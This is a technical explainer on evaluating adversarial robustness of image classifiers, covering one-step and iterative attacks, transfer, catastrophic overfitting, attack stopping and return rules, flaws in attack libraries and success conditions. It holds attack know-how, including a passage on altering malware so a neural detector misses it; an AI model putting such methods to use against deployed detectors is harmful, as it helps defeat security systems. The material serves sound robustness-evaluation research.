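Longer attacks remove almost all of the apparent gain. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained this Inception v3 model in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). At a budget of 16 levels, it classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, but only 1.5% of those from the iterative least-likely class method. The undefended model scored 29.5% and 0.7%. Under the basic iterative method, the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one, at 23.2% against 25.9%. The one-step and iterative tests used models from slightly different stages of training, but accuracy on unaltered images differed by at most 0.2 points.

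The gap is much smaller for a model trained on adversarial examples from an iterative attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so testing with one step still overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

### Transfer to other models

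An attacker without access to a model can make adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer. Taking more gradient steps doesn't always make transfer more likely. Kurakin and colleagues made examples on one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on another copy that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training data. Of the one-step examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second. The figure was 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely class method. They suggested that iterative attacks may fit one network's details too closely.

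These percentages count only examples that had already fooled the first copy, which favours the one-step attack because fewer of its examples fool that copy. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every altered image, the second copy misclassified 52% of the one-step examples and 51% of those from the basic iterative method. The one-step attack still did clearly better under a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the correct label is missing from the model's five most likely classes. Its success rate was 28%, compared with 17% for the iterative method.

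Dong and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a source model and a different target model. One-step examples transferred better than plain iterative ones in 22 of them, and iterative examples with momentum transferred better than both in all 24. For example, with Inception v3 as the source and Inception v4 as the target, one step succeeded on 28.2% of images, plain iteration on 22.8% and momentum on 48.8%. On the source model, plain iteration and momentum both succeeded every time, compared with 72.3% for one step. Momentum therefore removes most of the reason to prefer one-step examples for transfer. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes momentum's better transfer to more stable step directions.

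### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow and colleagues used one-step examples for adversarial training of a maxout network on handwritten digits, with a loss that weighted the original images and their altered copies equally. The network's error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on an undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. Both tests used one-step examples, so neither measured how well the network resists an iterative attack.

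Kurakin and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method, at a budget of 16 levels, raised their ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.6% on unaltered images to 87.0% on altered ones.

They called this label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its step, and the resulting pattern is simple enough for the network to learn to recognise it as a clue to that label. When they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the correct label, accuracy fell as expected, from 77.3% on unaltered images to 72.0% on altered ones. They advised evaluators to avoid one-step attacks that use the correct label, or to replace that label with the model's prediction.

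*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, because its experiments produced the same effect without using correct labels to make the training examples. It argues that after one-step training, the gradient at the altered image can point slightly against the gradient at the original, so a step that should raise the loss lowers it. This happens in the one-pixel example, where a full step lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.25. The two explanations are compatible, but the geometric one implies that avoiding the correct label does not fully prevent the effect.

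### Why one-step training can go wrong

Training on one-step examples rewards a network for low loss at the points the attack finds. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much, or its loss can become so curved near each image that a single step misses harmful changes that still exist. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. They called it a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

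The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed several signs of gradient masking. On the undefended model, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the trained model. The trained model's gradients were longer on average, so small gradients don't explain the difference. The table above also shows that a random step followed by a gradient step caused more errors on the trained model than two gradient steps did, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

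Transferred examples also exposed the weakness. The trained model had a 26.6% error rate on one-step examples made on it, and about 36% on those made on other models. Examples made on the trained model were also less effective against undefended models. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, in addition to any resistance the model had gained.

Tramèr and colleagues responded by training partly on adversarial examples generated on other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained can't influence. For Inception ResNet v2, this cut the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It did not protect the models against white-box iterative attacks.

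### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. A network gains some robustness, then loses it within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded it in a CIFAR-10 network around epoch 23, at a budget of 8/255.

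| Measurement on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who tested only with the one-step attack would think the network's robustness had doubled. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed region around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is near 0 if the gradients are almost at right angles. The network's loss went from nearly linear around each image, where a single step works well, to so curved that a single step was almost useless.

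Wong and colleagues seemed to have found a simple fix, which was to start each training step from a random point. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks against a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
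| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

A random start gave most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. But the collapse returned with a larger step, and later work showed that it also returns with a larger budget or longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero again. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

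Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ten-step PGD training that forced every pixel to end at one extreme of its allowed range, as it does after a full signed step. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of variety did no harm.

They argued that the random start mainly makes the changes shorter, which keeps them where the linear approximation is better. After a random start and a step of 10/255, the average change is about as long in the Euclidean norm as a plain signed step of 7/255. When they used that plain step with no randomness, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. (They ended training before any collapse in both cases.)

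Small, shallow networks can also collapse in this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, the small patterns that the layer matches against every part of an image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters. However, plain one-step training on ImageNet did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255.

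### Preventing the collapse

If misaligned gradients cause the collapse, a direct remedy is to penalise misalignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows with the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, and in a separate test of up to 200 epochs. It also made training take about three times as long as plain one-step training, which cancels much of the time saved by avoiding PGD.

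You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, changed the training loss and left the one-step attack as it was. Write f for the network's logits on the original image, f′ for its logits on the altered one and ∇L(f) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The new loss is

L(f) + (f′ − f) · ∇L(f) + ¼‖f′ − f‖₂²

The first term is the loss on the original image, the second estimates how much the attack raises it, and the third penalises any change in the logits. You and Lee proved that the sum is never less than the ordinary loss on the altered image. Suppose an attack swaps the cat and dog logits in the earlier example of a cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0. The ordinary loss is then 1.41 and the new loss is 1.49.

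The new loss also penalizes changes in the logits that happen to help. If the altered picture had logits 3, 0 and 0, the ordinary loss would be about 0.10 and the new one 0.33. A network with a sharply curved loss therefore gains less from making a single step land somewhere harmless, because the step still changes the logits.

You and Lee report that the new loss significantly improved the robustness of existing one-step training methods without adding much training time, and that the trained networks had smoother losses. Their bound applies only to the altered image that the one-step attack produces, not to worse points the attack missed, so a network trained this way still needs testing with a strong iterative attack.

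## When should an attack stop, and which point should it return?

An iterative attack visits many points, but a robustness test usually scores only one of them per input. The attack's developer therefore has to choose a stopping rule and a return rule. The stopping rule ends the search, for example after 100 steps or as soon as the model makes a mistake. The return rule picks which point to score.

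When an attack stops and which point it returns are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because an attack that stops at its first success normally returns that success. In this section, an iterate counts as a success if the model gives it a wrong label. An attack that always runs for 100 steps could return the last iterate, the one with the highest loss, or the one closest to the original image. The measured robust accuracy can depend on which it returns, even though the search is identical.

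### Four ways to combine the rules

The pseudocode below is PGD with T steps of size α. It can stop at the first success, run all the steps and return the last point, or run all the steps and return the best point seen.

```
z = starting point
best = none
repeat T times:
    z = project(z + α · sign(gradient of the loss at z))
    if the model mislabels z:
        if the rule is "first success": return z
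        if best is none or loss(z) > loss(best): best = z
if the rule is "last point" or best is none: return z
return best
```

The fourth combination searches for the smallest successful change. One way to do this is to run the attack repeatedly with different budgets:

```
low = 0, high = largest budget of interest
repeat 20 times:
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    run the attack with budget middle
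    if it succeeds: keep the result, high = middle
    otherwise: low = middle
return the last result kept
```

Suppose an attack takes four steps on each of five images, and a ten-class model classifies all five originals correctly. The table shows the loss after each step and whether the predicted label is correct.

| Image | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, right | 0.3, right | 0.4, right | 0.5, right |
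| B | 0.5, right | 1.4, wrong | 2.5, wrong | 3.1, wrong |
| C | 0.6, right | 0.9, wrong | 0.6, right | 0.5, right |
| D | 0.8, right | 1.2, wrong | 1.4, right | 1.5, right |
| E | 1.0, wrong | 0.6, right | 0.9, right | 1.6, wrong |

The same 20 iterates give three different robust accuracies:

| Return rule | Step returned for A, B, C, D, E | Images that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
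| Last point | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | A, C, D | 60% |
| Highest loss, whatever the label | 4, 4, 2, 4, 4 | A, D | 40% |
| First success | 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 | A | 20% |
| Highest loss among the successes | 4, 4, 2, 2, 4 | A | 20% |

Image D shows why the "best" point should not be chosen by loss alone. Its loss is highest at step 4, where the model labels it correctly, so the attack would return that point and discard the success at step 2. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in its general description of a gradient attack, which returns the most damaging iterate among those that fool the model.

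Picking the smallest successful change from these 20 iterates would also break B, C, D and E. A full search might break A as well, because it reruns the attack at other budgets and visits other points. It might also miss a success at a smaller budget, because halving the range assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would fail at every smaller one. An attack can fail at a large budget and succeed at a smaller one, even though a model that is robust within a large region is also robust within any smaller region inside it.

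Attacks with random restarts also need a rule for choosing which run's point to return. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* keeps the strongest adversarial example for each input across all runs.

### Why a wrong answer can become right again

If an attack continues after fooling a model, the model may go back to classifying the input correctly, because each step follows the slope of the loss at the current point and nothing in the update preserves a wrong label.

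A step can be too long. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the loss peaks at +3.5 levels, and the model is wrong whenever the loss is above 0.69. With steps of three levels, the attack first reaches +3, where the loss is 0.85 and the model is wrong. The next step reaches +6, where the loss is 0.55 and the model is right. The slope there points back toward +3, so the attack keeps alternating between the two points. If it returns the last point, it succeeds with nine steps but fails with ten.

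The fast gradient sign method's single step of 8 levels overshoots in the same way, but the method has no earlier iterate to return. A budget of 3 levels would have succeeded, because the model answers wrongly between about +2 and +5 levels. A larger budget can therefore make a one-step attack less successful, even though it cannot raise the model's true robust accuracy.

With more than two classes, the predicted label can also become correct again while the loss is still rising. At step 2, image D's loss of 1.2 means the correct class has a probability of about 30%, and some other class could have 35%. At step 4, the correct class is down to about 22%. If the remaining 78% is spread over the other nine classes so that none has more than 20%, the correct class is again the most probable, and the image is no longer an adversarial example.

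In one version of the iterative least-likely class method, the attacker picks the target again at every step. Raising the probability of one class can make another the least likely, and that class then becomes the next target.

### A stopping rule for a one-step attack

A one-step attack seems to leave nothing to stop, but its step length can serve as the search. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, described a Python library whose fast gradient sign method works this way. It computes the gradient once and then looks for the smallest ε at which

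x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

fools the model. The user doesn't have to choose ε. According to the documentation of a later version, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the attack gradually increases the step until the model misclassifies the image, and by default it tries 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1. Neighbouring sizes are then about a quarter of a pixel level apart.

In the one-pixel example, this search succeeds at about 2 levels, while the ordinary attack with a budget of 8 fails. Trying the sizes in increasing order matters because a halving search that began at 8 would fail on its first attempt and move on to larger steps.

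The search needs only one backward pass, but up to 1,000 forward passes to check the labels. Only about 31 of the default step sizes lie within the common budget of 8/255, and successes at larger sizes fall outside a threat model with that budget.

Rauber and colleagues built the library around the smallest adversarial change because they considered it the most comparable measure of robustness. They define a model's robustness as the average size of this change over many inputs. No practical attack finds the true minimum, so they advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found for each input.

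These sizes also give the robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 3, 5, 9, 14 and 20 levels. The average is 10.2, and robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4 levels, 60% at 8 and 20% at 16. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents this as an advantage of its minimum-norm attack, since one run covers every budget.

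If only one perturbation budget matters, finding the exact minimum perturbation is unnecessary. Foolbox later added a threshold option that lets its attacks stop once they reach a given perturbation size, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI.

Two papers can therefore both report results for the fast gradient sign method but use different attacks. Papernot and colleagues suggest reporting CleverHans results as accuracy at a stated ε, such as 0.3, because that library takes a single step of the size the user sets. Both libraries' reports also recommend stating the version number.

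### Instantaneous and cumulative accuracy

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) noticed the effect of the stopping rule while testing a new kind of classifier, whose internal representations lie mostly in a low-dimensional space. They found that these networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, but two of their experiments seemed to conflict, because the attack in one made smaller changes and yet fooled the networks more often. The main difference was that this attack repeated its steps until the model made a mistake, while the other took a fixed number of steps.

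To study this, they defined two accuracies. Let y(x; k) be the label that the model gives to input x after k attack steps, and let m be the number of inputs. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Instantaneous accuracy looks only at step k:

a_I(k) = 1 − (1/m) · Σᵢ 1[y(xᵢ; k) ≠ y(xᵢ; 0)]

Cumulative accuracy counts an input as broken if the label differed at any step up to k:

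a_C(k) = 1 − (1/m) · Σᵢ max_{1 ≤ j ≤ k} 1[y(xᵢ; j) ≠ y(xᵢ; 0)]

Both formulas compare the label with the model's original answer rather than the correct one, so an image that the model originally misclassified counts as unbroken until its label changes. For the five images above, all classified correctly at first, instantaneous accuracy over the four steps is 80%, 40%, 80% and 60%, and cumulative accuracy is 80%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Robust accuracy is the final instantaneous value under the last-point rule and the final cumulative value under the first-success rule.

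Sanyal and colleagues tracked cumulative and instantaneous accuracy on one of their networks under the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely class method, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1. Instantaneous accuracy rose and fell, while cumulative accuracy, which by definition can't rise, dropped faster overall and settled at a much lower value. They concluded that an attack with a fixed number of steps is significantly weaker than one that stops at the first misclassification.

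Other results in the paper suggest that the difference can be large. The basic iterative method, run until the model made a mistake, fooled a network of this design on more than 99% of inputs with a budget of 0.01. In the main results, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, about three times that budget, left such networks with accuracies between 25% and 79%. The attacks also differed in step size and number of steps, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason to doubt the higher accuracies.

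### Attacks that discard their successes

Pintor and colleagues found the same weakness in Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), four widely used Python libraries. The libraries' PGD implementations returned the last iterate even if it failed and an earlier one had succeeded. For example, the loop in CleverHans' TensorFlow code stops only when it reaches the requested number of steps, and it returns whatever point it holds then.

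They call such a case a silent success. Their test flags an input if the returned point does not fool the model but an earlier iterate did. This is one of six checks they propose for finding faults in an attack.

They applied the test to attacks from earlier papers, using 100 test inputs per model. One defence was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the few largest outputs of each layer and so makes the network's output jump between very similar images. Another applied random transformations to each image before classifying it.

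| Defence | PGD steps in the original test | Inputs with a silent success | Robust accuracy in the original test | Robust accuracy after all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50 | 23% | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 10 | 33% | 32% | 0% |

The return rule doesn't explain the whole fall in either row. Pintor and colleagues also increased the number of steps and averaged the loss over many randomly shifted copies of each image, 2,000 of them for k-winners-take-all, to get more useful gradients. The effects can be roughly separated for k-winners-take-all. Counting the 23% of silent successes as broken would lower robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%, so most of the remaining fall to 9% must come from the other repairs.

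The same subtraction doesn't work for random transformations, because 33% is more than the 32% of inputs that survived. This is probably because the model can give different answers to the same image, so a point that fooled it once may not fool it again during scoring. The test also flagged 3% and 5% of inputs under two versions of Auto-PGD, although Auto-PGD returns the best point it has found.

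Pintor and colleagues also found silent successes outside image classification. They tested an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. The attack alters a program's file without changing what the program does. For 12 of 100 malicious programs, the attack found a version that evaded detection but discarded it.

PGD with 100 steps had no silent successes on two other models, an undefended network with a robust accuracy of 0% and an adversarially trained network with 48%. If the loss changes smoothly, an attack that has fooled the model tends to keep fooling it, so the last point works as well as any earlier successful one. The flaw matters most on models with a jagged loss, whose robustness gradient attacks already overestimate.

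AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, has a related problem. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This doesn't affect the score when the attacked model is also the scored model, because the attack counts as a failure either way. But it matters if the attacker wants to transfer the result to another model, because the strongest failed attempt might fool that model, while the original image almost certainly won't.

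### Have the libraries been fixed?

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, report that the standard PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART do not check for success during the loop. Without this check, an attack can't stop when it succeeds or pick out a successful iterate afterwards.

| Library | Version with the flaw | Later evidence about its PGD |
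|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | No check for success in 2025 |
| ART | 1.11.0 | No check for success in 2025 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.3 | No check for success in 2025 |
| Torchattacks | 3.2.6 | Source code from July 2026 still returns the last point |

By default, the Torchattacks version of PGD starts from a random point, takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and returns the final point. It never compares the model's prediction with the correct label. The same library's version of Auto-PGD tracks the highest loss so far, so not every attack in the library has this flaw.

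Foolbox changed this rule between versions. In version 2, the option "return_early" was on by default and made each PGD run stop at its first success. To find the smallest successful change, version 2 repeated these runs in a 20-round search over the budget, adjusting the step size in proportion. In Foolbox 3, the documented settings for PGD are the step size, the number of steps and whether to start from a random point. An evaluator who upgraded and called an attack of the same name would have switched from searching for the smallest change to taking fixed steps and returning the last point.

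ARES, another attack library, has a PGD option called "use_best", which is off by default. Users of any of these libraries can also fix the return rule without editing the library. Pintor and colleagues recommend wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point and returns it. The AttackBench benchmark does this for all 102 implementations it tests, by wrapping the model to track every point an attack tries. It also stops any attack that exceeds a fixed number of forward and backward passes and returns the best adversarial example found so far. Cinà and colleagues did this without changing the attacks' code.

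Two implementations of an attack can differ in strength even if both return the correct point. AttackBench gives each attack an optimality score, which equals 100% if the attack always matches the smallest change that any tested attack found. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. The return rule can't explain this gap, because the benchmark keeps the best point in both cases. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

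### How much computation does stopping save?

When PGD succeeds, it usually succeeds quickly. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the median image took three steps to break. On twelve defended models, the attack was allowed 1,000 steps, but the images it broke took a median of two or three steps on each model and a mean of between three and eight.

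Stopping at the first success therefore saves more than 99% of the steps on a typical image where the attack succeeds, but none where it fails, so the total saving depends on how robust the model is. One of the defended models, a ConvNeXt-L network, classifies 77.48% of the 50,000 ImageNet test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 58.15% under this attack. Taking 1,000 steps on every correctly classified image would require about 38.7 million steps. Stopping at the first success reduces this to 29.1 million, a quarter fewer. On an undefended model, where the attack succeeds on nearly every image within a few steps, it would eliminate almost all of the steps.

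Most of the remaining computation goes to attacks that will never succeed, so Doldo and colleagues added a rule for stopping them. PGD with a fixed step size often ends up moving among the same few points at the edge of the allowed region, much like the alternation between +3 and +6 above. If an iterate exactly equals an earlier one, its gradient is also the same, so the attack will repeat the same sequence forever. The attack can then stop without missing anything, because it has already checked every point in that sequence. To save memory, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each iterate instead of the whole image.

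For the ConvNeXt-L network, this reduced the 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. The reduction was 42% to 92% for the five ImageNet models and 46% to 96% for three CIFAR-10 models. Four models were tested on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The reduction was over 95% for two of them and under 2% for the other two, because their runs rarely entered a cycle. The rule did not change robust accuracy for any of the twelve models.

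The rule works only if the attack has a fixed step size and no momentum, since otherwise the next step depends on more than the current point. The model must also be deterministic.

An evaluator can also use the saved steps to search further. When Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a random point after each cycle, up to 500 total steps per image, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points on the seven CIFAR models they tested. For these models, the main benefit of stopping early was reduced computation.

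### When is it safe to stop at the first success?

Stopping at the first success gives the same robust accuracy as running all the steps and returning the best success if the attacked model is also the one scored, the model is deterministic, and scoring depends only on the predicted label. Both attacks then visit the same points up to the first success, and one wrong label is enough to count the input as not robust. Further steps could find a more confident error, but that wouldn't change the robust accuracy.

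The first condition fails when an attacker makes examples on one model to use on another. A point that has just crossed the first model's boundary may still lie on the correct side of the second model's boundary. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The original test ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change, on the undefended network and gave the images to the defended one, which had a robust accuracy of 74%. Accuracy fell to about 1% when Pintor and colleagues used PGD to seek confident errors and replaced the compression step with an approximation that has usable gradients. They attribute DeepFool's poor transfer to its failure to seek confident errors, but here too both changes were made at once, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

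If an attack barely crosses the decision boundary, even small differences between the attacked version and the scored version can undo its success. For example, saving the altered image as a file with 256 levels per value may round it back across the boundary.

The second condition fails for randomised defences. Suppose a model mislabels a certain image 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. An attack that checks the label after each of 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one error and stopping there. If the evaluator scores the returned image again, the model will be right 90% of the time. If the evaluator counts the first error as final, the attack is recorded as a success although it achieved nothing. Counting that error may be fair if the threat model allows the attacker 50 attempts, but then the evaluator should also test the unaltered image 50 times.

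Stopping early also hurts an attack's score on tests such as AttackBench, which measure how small a successful change can be, because the first success is seldom the smallest. Cinà and colleagues found that the VFGA attack was remarkably fast because it stops early, but that its success rate and optimality dropped notably on more complex models.

The third condition fails if the model's confidence matters as well as its label, because the model's first wrong answer often has low confidence.

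## Is a changed label enough to count as success?

Every robustness test needs a success condition, the rule that decides whether a perturbed input counts as a successful attack. The loosest common rule is that the model mislabels the input. This is enough to compute the attacked model's robust accuracy, but it may not be enough if the attacker needs a particular error or if the perturbed input goes to a slightly different system.

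### Conditions in use

Rauber and colleagues built five success conditions into Foolbox and let users add their own:

- The predicted class differs from the original class (the default).
- The original class is not among the k most probable classes.
- The probability of the original class is below a threshold.
- The predicted class is a chosen target class.
- The probability of a chosen target class is above a threshold.

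Another possible condition is any wrong label with at least a minimum confidence.

If the original class is the correct one, most of these conditions are stricter versions of the first. The second condition is the same as the first when k = 1 and becomes stricter as k grows. Whether the two probability conditions are stricter depends on their thresholds. With ten classes, a probability below 10% for the correct class guarantees a wrong label, but a probability below 40% does not. A target class with a probability above 50% is always the predicted class, while a target class with 30% may not be.

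The stricter conditions have no fixed order among themselves. Suppose a model with four classes gives these probabilities to four altered pictures of a cat, and the attacker's target class is truck:

| Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Any wrong label | Wrong label with at least 80% confidence | Cat outside the top two | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | yes | no | no | no |
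| 8% | 90% | 1% | 1% | yes | yes | no | no |
| 20% | 30% | 28% | 22% | yes | no | yes | no |
| 35% | 15% | 40% | 10% | yes | no | no | yes |

All four pictures meet the loosest condition, but each of the other three conditions is met by only one picture, a different one each time.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which wrong label counts as success. Carlini and Wagner attacked CIFAR-10 images with every wrong class as the target and recorded results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest. Their own attack always succeeded, changing the images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51, respectively. The fast gradient sign method, with a search for the smallest step that worked, succeeded on 99% of images for the easiest target, 51% for a random one and 1% for the hardest.

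These rates can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image. Without a limit on the change, any attack should eventually succeed, if only by turning the image into a picture of another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting the size of the change for such attacks instead of the success rate.

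They also point out that an untargeted attack can miss examples that a targeted one finds, even though its success condition is looser. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in one particular wrong class. Lowering confidence in the correct class can spread the lost probability over several other classes without any of them becoming more probable than the correct one, as happened to image D in the previous section. It is therefore worth trying both kinds of attack, even if any wrong label counts as success.

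### Inputs the model already got wrong

Carlini and colleagues note that papers commonly require the model to classify the original input correctly, but that some count an attack as successful whenever the altered input's label differs from the original's.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack breaks 40 of those. Of the 20 images that the model got wrong from the start, 12 change label under the attack, and 4 of those 12 end up with the correct label. The same results then give several different figures:

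| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken images, out of those classified correctly at first | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Images with a wrong label after the attack | (40 + 16) / 100 | 56% |
| Images whose label changed | (40 + 12) / 100 | 52% |
| Images classified correctly both before and after | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The last figure is the robust accuracy. The third row counts the four corrected images as successes for the attacker, although the attack fixed the model's mistakes on them. An attack can do this when it moves an image away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label.

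The measure in the first row has a different problem because it doesn't account for how often the model is right without an attack. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those, while model B classifies 60 correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 24. Under attack, A still classifies 45 images correctly and B only 36. Yet B looks more robust by this measure, because the attack's success rate is 40% on B and 50% on A.

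Images that a model already misclassifies also lower the average size of a change. Carlini and Wagner point out that if any wrong class will do, an attack on a model with 80% accuracy needs no change on the other 20% of images. Their CIFAR-10 network had about this accuracy, and they tested it on the first 1,000 test images. If about 200 of those needed no change, the average of 0.17 for the easiest target corresponds to about 0.21 for the images that the network classified correctly. For ImageNet, they avoided the problem by using only images that the model classified correctly.

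### Why the first wrong answer is fragile

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes ends at most one step beyond the decision boundary, and a minimum-norm attack is designed to end close to it. DeepFool, for example, calculates where the nearest boundary would be if the model were linear, steps towards it, and repeats this until the label changes.

The 1,000-feature linear model from the section on the fast gradient method shows why such a point is fragile. Its logit starts at 2.5 and falls by 50e when the attacker changes every feature by e in the harmful direction, so the label flips once e exceeds 0.05. The table below compares a point just past the boundary with one much farther out. The noise in the table randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 for each feature. The second model in the table has the opposite sign on 100 of the 1,000 weights but gives the original input the same logit.

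| Change to each feature | Attacked model's confidence in the wrong class | Chance that noise restores the correct label | Second model's confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 51% | about 36% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 92% | practically zero | 82% |

The attacked model misclassifies both points. The first point often fails under noise, and the second model still classifies it correctly. The second point succeeds in all three cases but requires almost twice the change.

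Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after the pixel values were rounded to save the image. Their attack treats these values as continuous. They found that rounding rarely matters for the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1, but that their own attack's changes were small enough for it to matter. When rounding spoiled an example, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this always succeeded.

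The same fragility affects transfer to other models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found that they lie close together in both adversarial and non-adversarial directions. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer, although the boundaries don't coincide exactly.

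Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used maximum-confidence attacks for the transfer experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* because confident errors are more likely to transfer. Their attack continues after the label changes and stops only when another step hardly improves the objective, typically after about a hundred steps.

An example that the attacked model misclassifies with high confidence may still not transfer to other models. If the attacked model's loss is very irregular, the attack may reach a local maximum specific to that model, and the example can fail even on a model of the same type trained on different data. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, whose loss varies less from one training set to another, are usually better sources of transferable examples.

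An evaluator who knows how the input will be altered can also include that alteration in the success condition. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend searching for examples that fool the model under a moderate number of different random choices. For instance, a test could require the model to mislabel nine out of ten noisy copies. This is a more direct measure of whether the example survives than the model's confidence.

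### The confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ (kappa), that controls how far past the boundary it goes. For a target class t, the Euclidean version of the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i ≠ t} zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small, and the constant c sets the weight given to fooling the model. Inside f, max_{i ≠ t} zᵢ − z_t is the highest logit of any other class minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class is ahead and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so extending the lead beyond κ does not reduce f any further.

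The picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and the target is dog, so f starts at 2 − 1 = 1. If the attack brings cat and dog level at 1.5, f is 0. With κ = 0, f can't fall further, so the attack can only lower the total by making the change smaller, and it settles at the boundary. With κ = 1, f continues to fall until dog leads by 1, for instance with logits of 1, 2 and 0.

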